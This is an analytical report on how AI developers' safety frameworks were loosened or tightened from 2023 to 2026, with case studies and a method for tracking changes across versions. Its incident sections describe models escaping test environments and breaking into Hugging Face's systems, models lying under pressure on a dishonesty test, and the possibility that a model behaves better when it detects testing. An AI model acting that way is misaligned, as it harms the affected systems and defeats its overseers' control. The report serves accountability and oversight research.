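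Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this influenced the decision.

### What version 2 obliges OpenAI to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how far version 2 binds the company. It uses affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easier or harder. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it.

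The researchers applied the same idea to clauses that affect the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They classified each clause by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action; only demands and refusals leave no discretion. They also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in published research.

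They found that version 2 requests some testing in three of the 24 categories and some research in three more, but demands testing in none. In their reading, it also encourages OpenAI to release models with medium capability for severe harm and allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendations. One of the firmest rules they found is that the advisers cannot "filibuster" a management decision.

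The conclusion that OpenAI guarantees nothing partly follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't force anyone to do anything because it is materially just a PDF file, but that is true of every voluntary policy. A policy on catastrophes was also never meant to cover many of the 24 categories, such as unequal performance across groups of users.

Coggins and colleagues' point about the chief executive is stronger, though it doesn't show that OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025. The 2023 framework already let management act without the advisory group and allowed the release of medium-risk models. The board can reverse management's decisions in both versions. Coggins and colleagues doubt the board committee's independence because they believed Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead it, but he had left it in September 2024.

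OpenAI weakened some internal checks. OpenAI's 2023 framework required management to consult the board when appointing the advisory group, and required a Preparedness team to send monthly risk reports to the board and the group. Version 2 drops both requirements and assigns no duties to a team of that name. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

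### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI brought back some of the dropped risks in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on AI. It covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a much lower threshold than in version 2. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory, sets no capability levels for it and prefers to look for misuse after release. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

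On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that developing and testing models internally was becoming more dangerous. It cited early evidence about its model Astra and an incident in which another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the framework as dating from 2023, but version 2 had already changed its levels, risk categories and release rule.

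OpenAI immediately tightened its working rules on automated monitoring, which had covered only some of the training and testing in which models use tools. It now required monitoring for all such reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

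In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any model reached the critical level, but no new framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, used version 2's thresholds to place Astra at that level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later under the same framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections from training to release, including isolated test environments and monitoring.

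This matters because version 2 calls for halting further development at the critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI has described in detail how it protected Astra and why it considered those protections sufficient. But that description covers only one model, and without a general standard outsiders can't tell whether the next critical model will get the same protections.

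### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind called its first Frontier Safety Framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. The framework set capability thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The company aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

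In the February 2025 version, Google replaced those intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly. It also softened its language about pausing. Under the 2024 framework, if a model set off an early warning before protections were ready, Google would put development or release on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing a threshold unprotected. In 2025 Google said only that its response might include a pause.

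Google both narrowed and expanded its list of dangers. It dropped the threshold for autonomy, which had covered models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. It widened biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, two months before OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological ones. It also added a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control, and proposed automated monitoring of a model's reasoning once the model was capable enough to attempt this.

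Google's second framework was more specific about security than its first, which listed several levels of protection against theft but did not assign them to thresholds. The second recommended a level for each threshold, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. But Google presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols itself might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It did not promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the least careful developer, both of which OpenAI promised two months later.

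Google's third version, from September 2025, mostly tightened the rules. It added a threshold for models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, citing Google's own research on how AI manipulates people. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own rules five months earlier. Google also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that cross its AI research thresholds, because such models could be dangerous before public release.

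### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, contains a limit that can move without being rewritten. Meta treats a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta has identified in advance. If a competitor releases a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model no longer meets that test. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own criteria for choosing risks, but OpenAI's weapons threshold avoids this problem by comparing new models with the tools available in 2021.

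Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the full text on 20 August. One of its conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check a numerical limit more easily than a promise to minimize risk sufficiently, but a model could meet this one while lying in almost half of the test cases.

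### Where the changes agree and differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loosened their testing schedules. OpenAI and Google stopped tying tests to fixed increases in computing power, while Anthropic first doubled the maximum time between full assessments. Their reasons are plausible, since new training methods can improve a model without much extra computing power. But it is easier for an outsider to check whether a company missed a deadline than whether it was right to judge a test unnecessary.

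OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's conditions are the most explicit, and Google attached the fewest. Anthropic went furthest in 2026, when it separated its own plans from the protections it recommends for the whole industry.

All three companies also tightened their rules in similar places, and now pay more attention to models that might act against their developers and to risks that arise inside the company before release. These additions mostly concern abilities that earlier models lacked, whereas several of the loosened rules would have applied to models the companies were about to build.

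The companies disagree most about which risks deserve a threshold and how high to set it. Google added manipulation to the risks it covers after OpenAI removed it. Doubling the pace of progress can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, while OpenAI's critical threshold requires a fivefold increase or a superhuman research agent. The companies also differ on when to stop: OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, Google's treats a pause as one possible response, and Anthropic has dropped its general commitment to pause.

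## What have developers done when a model came near a threshold?

A safety framework matters most when tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company must then decide whether the doubt justifies stronger protections or carrying on. AI developers have faced this decision repeatedly since 2025 and have not always made the same choice.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first applied its burden-of-proof rule to Claude Opus 4. The rule required the company to treat a model as over the threshold when it was in doubt. In one trial described in the model's system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a model), people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer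 rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections, including filters that block dangerous requests.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4 was below the next autonomy threshold, and later showed METR some of the unpublished evidence behind that decision.

The rule worked as written, but it required something Anthropic was ready to do, and switching on a filter is much easier than holding back a product. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes similar preparation. In June 2025, as its models were approaching its high threshold for biology, OpenAI set out the testing and security it was adding.

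A safeguard can also fail after a company has turned it on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's report. Because of the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

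### xAI's honesty limit, August 2025

One week after xAI published its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger worry when it can act on its own, as coding models do.

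A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. The result doesn't show whether xAI had made its models more honest or had worked on the score until it was low enough. But because the limit was a number, outsiders could at least see when xAI had made an exception to it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with high capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before such a model is used at large scale inside the company. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on a later page it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

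OpenAI defended the release by calling the framework's wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher's summary, OpenAI said the safeguards were meant to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

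OpenAI's reading would be a problem even if it was the intended one. It makes a safeguard depend on an ability that the company can't measure, so the safeguard will never apply unless the company treats "we don't know" as "yes", as Anthropic did with Opus 4. OpenAI treated it as "no". But the dispute is about what a sentence in the framework required, and it doesn't show that the release was dangerous.

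Google had a smaller dispute the same month over when a model counts as new. In its framework, Google promises new testing when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

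When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, the public used a new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the old one. Google may well have tested the new model properly, but it had published nothing that would let anyone check.

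### Asking the staff, February–May 2026

Anthropic had a different measurement problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which it also released in February. The entry-level researcher threshold still applied, though Anthropic dropped it later that month. The model did so well on most of the company's automated tests that the results could no longer show it was below the threshold. According to the system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought better tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

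People who use a model every day for research are well placed to notice what it can't do, but 16 is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The 16 also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, later wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing some thresholds would have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown (quoted in Gallagher). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

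Surveys can also give very different impressions depending on the question. Quartz (2026) reported that in March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. That is consistent with the February survey, because a tool can multiply someone's output without being able to replace them. Four times the output also doesn't mean that AI was improving four times as fast, which is closer to what the rewritten threshold measures.

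Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR, an outside reviewer, had seen unpublished material as well as the report. Anthropic was preparing changes to the public version, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one. Under the policy Anthropic had followed until February, a weak argument for low risk would have been enough to require stronger protections, even though it is not evidence of high risk.

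### Holding back Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected organizations so that they could repair important systems before similar models became common.

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision went beyond what its own rules required. This counts against the idea that a company will do only what its framework demands. But without a threshold, no written commitment would have prevented Anthropic from releasing the model. Reviewing the company's August risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz still found it odd that cyberattacks were not among its main threats.

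### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI said in July that models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had not been running monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

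OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its most advanced training runs and everyday use of its best models inside the company. Monitoring is expensive, so this was reasonable, but it was also circular. The company decided how closely to watch a model by estimating the model's abilities, which it needed tests to discover. A model is therefore most likely to surprise its developer during tests that the developer thought were safe enough to leave unmonitored.

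Nothing public suggests that OpenAI had once required monitoring for such tests and later relaxed the requirement, so the gap in monitoring looks more like an error than drift. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company could have avoided it by applying those safeguards to its own research.

Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped internal test environments that summer, and that some models broke into real systems. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. It also built a system that stops a task if a model seems to be trying to leave its test environment, and it blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters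 by default, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but this is hard to reconcile with Johnson's report that Anthropic's models had escaped test environments that summer.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

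The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the incident. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added that the company had called the change streamlining before a stock market listing.

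OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether a team still oversees those subjects. Without one, a group that looks only at biological risk and another that looks only at cyber risk could each miss a danger that spans both, much as NASA's specialized reviews did. A head of safety who receives reports from everyone could prevent this, but outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works.

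### Astra, August–September 2026

OpenAI's next big decision was about Astra. Because the model was still in development, it could be the first to which OpenAI applied the framework's requirement that models at the critical level have safeguards during development.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case |
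| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
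| 1 September | Rated Astra critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Announced Astra's release |

The evidence for the critical rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Outside the benchmarks, experts found that Astra could discover new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

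OpenAI acted before it had all of this. On 7 August it had several days of preliminary results and some expert opinion, and it treated its inability to rule out the critical level as a reason to tighten controls at once. Anthropic had handled Opus 4 the same way, but OpenAI had done the reverse when it faced uncertainty over GPT-5.3-Codex six months earlier. Tightening controls was also more burdensome than switching on a filter. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and on 18 August a significant amount of Astra work still had to be moved to safer systems.

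Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had held back the release of Mythos Preview in April, but that is different from interrupting development.

The pause was only partial, since OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and any work on Astra that met the new controls. The company itself judged both that Astra was critical and that the safeguards were good enough. It announced the two judgments together, so the formal rating didn't stop any work. The pause resulted from the provisional finding on 7 August.

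To support its view of the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Failures fell by almost four-fifths, but about one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI was relying on its other filters and on limiting who could use the most advanced functions.

It also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it when its task was too hard. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the simulated cases and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards they have in public use. The difference is impressive, although a model that detected the test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

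OpenAI rated its model at the highest level in its framework and accepted delays as a result, which is what should happen when a limit works. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced training run of this kind continues. The company described full safety cases, the detailed arguments that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal, and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

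### Anthropic meets its research threshold, August–November 2026

By August, Anthropic's threshold for automated research depended mainly on whether the pace of AI progress had doubled. In its second Risk Report, the company judged that it had not. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason was that its best tests had again become too easy for its models. Mowshowitz complained that at several points Anthropic essentially conceded his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

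Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the complete report, calculated 1.97 from the unpublished figures and thought the public version had understated the acceleration. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the August judgment could reasonably have gone either way.

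Anthropic changed its position in a series of documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

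The last two statements are compatible. The system card covered one model, which did not seem close to able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, while the filing covered the pace the company expected from future models. Declaring a threshold crossed based on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, because test results describe research that has already happened. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts, so outsiders can't judge its reasons. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

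METR's work gives the finding some independent support. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR looked at internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to AI.

The admission also committed Anthropic to less than it once would have, because the company had since turned the strictest security it expected at this threshold into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. If Karnofsky is right that thresholds with burdensome requirements create pressure to find that a model hasn't crossed them, it should be easier to be candid when the requirements are lighter.

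### The pauses announced on 30 November

On 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed three separate restrictions, which some news reports ran together:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse, because it had found them "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need.
- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
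- It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before pretraining began, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

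The release pause resembles the older if-then commitments, because Anthropic tested a safeguard, found it inadequate and held back its models. But Amodei presented the restrictions as voluntary, and under its current policy Anthropic commits to a delay only in narrow circumstances that depend on competitors. The company can therefore decide for itself when it has done enough.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop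 the next one.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, which suggests that a pause need not be as commercially disastrous as people at the company had feared. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours of a major breakthrough at Anthropic.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to use its computers for the next stage, in which case the delay would hardly set it back. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access to its models much like an employee's, and they may be able to find out whether the pause is genuine.

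## How can cumulative change be tracked across versions and exceptions?

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who compares the newest version with the first can see how much each original promise has changed, but will miss any promise that Anthropic added later and then dropped. Comparing each version with the one before it shows every change, but not their cumulative effect. A good record includes both comparisons and a list of the times the company departed from a rule without rewriting it.

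### Building the record

A researcher could build such a record in a spreadsheet, in seven steps:

1. Save every version, with the dates on which the company announced it and put it into effect. Save the related documents too. Anthropic's include its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its Risk Reports and a policy on reporting violations.
2. Split the text into single commitments, each with one action and one condition. A promise to test every three months and after every fourfold growth in effective compute is two commitments, because a company could keep one and drop the other.
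3. Give each commitment a permanent number, and match it across versions by what it requires, whatever the company calls it.
4. Code each change as tightened, loosened, clarified, moved or removed. A new commitment counts as tightened. A change counts as clarified only if it would not alter the decision in any realistic case.
5. Record how binding the wording is: a firm promise, a promise with conditions, an aim, or a recommendation to others. Note who decides whether a condition holds.
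6. Compare the commitment with both the previous version and the first, and log exceptions on a separate sheet.
7. Date each change against new safety findings, model releases and moves by competitors.

Anthropic makes the first step fairly easy by keeping its old texts online. Its list of versions links to redlines (marked-up copies that show every edit) for five of the eight revisions, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite like 3.0 would be almost unreadable anyway, so researchers have to match commitments by hand where the text changed most.

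A promise coded as "moved" needs a second check, because it can be weaker in its new place even if the wording is unchanged. For example, the goals in Anthropic's Roadmap are not binding, so a promise moved there from the policy would become a nonbinding goal.

Exceptions need their own sheet because they leave the policy's text unchanged. Each entry should give the rule, what the company did instead, who approved it, what protection remained, when the exception ends and whether the company later changed the rule. The last item matters because a company may change a rule after departing from it. Anthropic listed four of its own lapses in 2024, and in three of those cases it then changed or clarified the rule in version 2.0. In one of these, staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update.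 In the fourth case, testers had left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, and Anthropic kept the aim and began tracking the gaps.

A researcher who compares the policy versions with the list of lapses can see that some of the lapses became the new rule. Read separately, the two sources show only some relaxed testing rules and a few minor lapses. Changing a rule to match a lapse can be reasonable. Anthropic said, for example, that finishing one set of tests three days late had made them better. But baselines also drift this way, so the record should make these changes easy to find.

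The timing of a rule change is easy to over-interpret. Suppose the leading developers together release an important model about once every three weeks, at irregular intervals. A date picked at random would then have a 76 per cent chance (1 − e^(−30/21)) of falling within 30 days after a release. A company loosening a rule soon after a rival's launch would therefore be very weak evidence that the launch prompted the change. Researchers should choose the time window and the kinds of event before looking at the changes, and those events should include safety findings that might have justified the changes.

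### Eight commitments compared

The table applies the method to eight commitments, using the wording of Anthropic's version 1.0 and Anthropic's version 3.4, the current policy.

| Commitment | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Change since 3.3 | Change since 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Will pause training or delay release | Will delay in two situations that depend on competitors; would "strongly consider" it in others | None | Loosened |
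| Be able to afford a pause | Will manage plans and finances to support one | No such promise | None | Removed |
| Test at fixed intervals | After every fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | No fixed interval for tests; a Risk Report every three to six months | None | Loosened |
| Ignore rivals' dangerous models when judging risk | Yes, except perhaps in an extreme emergency | Comparison with rivals may help justify going ahead, with extra approval | None | Loosened |
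| Publish changes to the policy | Before they take effect | By the day they take effect | None | Loosened |
| Show staff the complete risk assessment | No requirement | At least 200 employees | Loosened | Tightened |
| Disclose each cut from the public risk assessment | No requirement | Yes | Tightened | Tightened |
| Stop states from stealing a model that greatly speeds up AI research | Not yet defined | Recommended to the whole industry, not promised | None | None |

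The two result columns agree in only two rows. The comparison with version 3.3 shows only a couple of small adjustments to Anthropic's reporting, in opposite directions. The comparison with version 1.0 shows much larger changes: Anthropic has weakened its promises about when to stop and strengthened its promises about what to disclose. These eight rows illustrate the method and are not a random sample, so the number of rows with each code can't be generalized to the whole policy.

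The row on staff access has opposite results depending on which earlier version is used for comparison. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must see a complete report, but the first version did not require such reports at all. Both codes are correct, so a critic of the company could quote the first comparison and a defender the second.

The promise about rivals' models comes from a footnote in version 1.0. Anthropic wrote that a model's safety level might fall if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information available from other companies' models, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The current policy has no such rule.

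In the last row, neither comparison shows a change, although Anthropic made a strong promise and later withdrew it. Version 1.0 left the protections for such advanced models to be decided later. By May 2025, Anthropic's version 2.2 required security against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Version 3.0 turned that requirement into a recommendation for the industry. Because the promise was added after version 1.0 and removed before version 3.3, comparisons with those versions don't show it.

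The same thing happened to a requirement about misaligned goals. Under version 2.2, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from such goals to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that version 3.0 no longer commits the company to making that case, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. A tracker should therefore add a third comparison, against the strictest version of each commitment so far.

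### Where the coding can go wrong

Counting changes can give a misleading picture of how much a policy has changed. Anthropic's log has eleven headed entries for version 2.0 and five for version 3.4. It has only two sentences for version 3.0, which ended the general commitment to pause, and one of them points to a separate announcement, so that rewrite would count as the smallest of the three changes. Splitting the text into individual commitments helps, but a promise to correct the formatting of a report would still count as much as a promise to stop training. One rough way to weight commitments is to ask whether breaking one could stop the company from training or releasing a model. Whoever assigns the weights should do so before learning whether each commitment became stronger or weaker.

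Comparing thresholds by name can miss real changes and report false ones. Anthropic kept the heading "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" when it rewrote that threshold in version 3.3, so a program that matched thresholds by heading would find no change. Anthropic has also renamed version 3.0's "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" threshold to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" while keeping the same definition. The program would report that Anthropic had removed one sabotage threshold and added another.

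Redefining one term can change many commitments at once. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. In version 3.4, the term covers only the very worst that advanced AI could do, and the examples are threats to humanity's survival and the breakdown of systems on which the whole world depends. Both sets are only examples, and Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning. But the new examples are far worse, so an event that kills several thousand people is no longer clearly included. A researcher who codes promises but not definitions could record a weapons threshold that mentions "catastrophic" damage as unchanged, although it now covers less.

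Some original promises were too vague to serve as a fixed baseline. In 2023 Anthropic promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses in its more dangerous models promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Nobody could calculate that deadline, so any later change to the promise is best coded as "unclear".

People also disagree about how firm the promise to pause was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI adds that this warning was much narrower in version 1.0 of the policy than in version 2.0.

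When readings differ like this, the researcher can code the change under both the strict reading and the lenient one. Both show that Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause. Even if Anthropic was always free to rewrite the policy, version 1.0 committed it to pausing while that text was in force, and version 3.4 does not. The readings differ on how much Anthropic loosened the commitment and how far outsiders should have relied on it.

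Careful readers will still classify some changes differently. Under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about version 2.0, one comment said that the old policy had predefined tests, whereas employees would now design tests as they went along. Another reader replied that the old policy had never specified any test in full. Both had a point, because version 1.0 set a pass mark of 50 per cent on a list of autonomy tasks, but Anthropic later described those tasks as placeholders.

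Experts disagree about current texts too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2, whereas GovAI says they were never a formal category, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing. Someone tracking the removal of cyberattacks from version 3.0 would therefore have recorded the loss of a covered threat under METR's reading, or of a promise to investigate one under GovAI's.

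Two people should therefore code the changes separately and publish how often they agreed. The raw percentage can overstate their reliability, because most commitments stay the same between versions. If both coders mark 70 per cent of commitments as unchanged, 20 per cent as loosened and 10 per cent as tightened, they would agree on 54 per cent by chance (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 80 per cent, Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which is only moderate agreement.

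Coders should not rely on a company's own label when classifying a change. Anthropic had aimed to update the public version of Claude's constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July 2026 it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the updated text, and recorded that it had "clarified the language". But training and preparing a model takes time, so the 90 days now start later. This looks like a small loosening, although the new starting point is easier to identify. The table's row on publishing policy changes is also debatable, since some coders would see no practical difference between publishing a change before it takes effect and publishing it on the day.

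Finally, a policy's wording and a company's practice can change separately. Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, but GovAI notes that the company did not lower any protection already in place. The release pause and training delay that Johnson and others reported on 30 November went further than the policy's wording required, and a comparison of versions would not show them. The record needs one column for what a company promises and another for what outsiders can confirm it does.

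### Existing trackers and ratings

Several organizations already collect part of this information. METR's comparison covers twelve companies and records which of nine common elements each safety framework contains. All twelve frameworks explain how the company will update them, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The comparison helps find gaps, but it mostly records whether an element is present. It would have recorded that Anthropic had a rule on testing frequency both before and after the company doubled the interval from three months to six. METR also uses only one version per company, and its December 2025 edition relies on Anthropic's version 2.2, which the company replaced two months later.

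A single record that covers several versions of a policy can mislead users. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has one such entry, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, which lists the policy as proposed in September 2023 and enacted in October 2024. A user could easily conclude that version 1.0 was only a draft, when it had been in force for more than a year.

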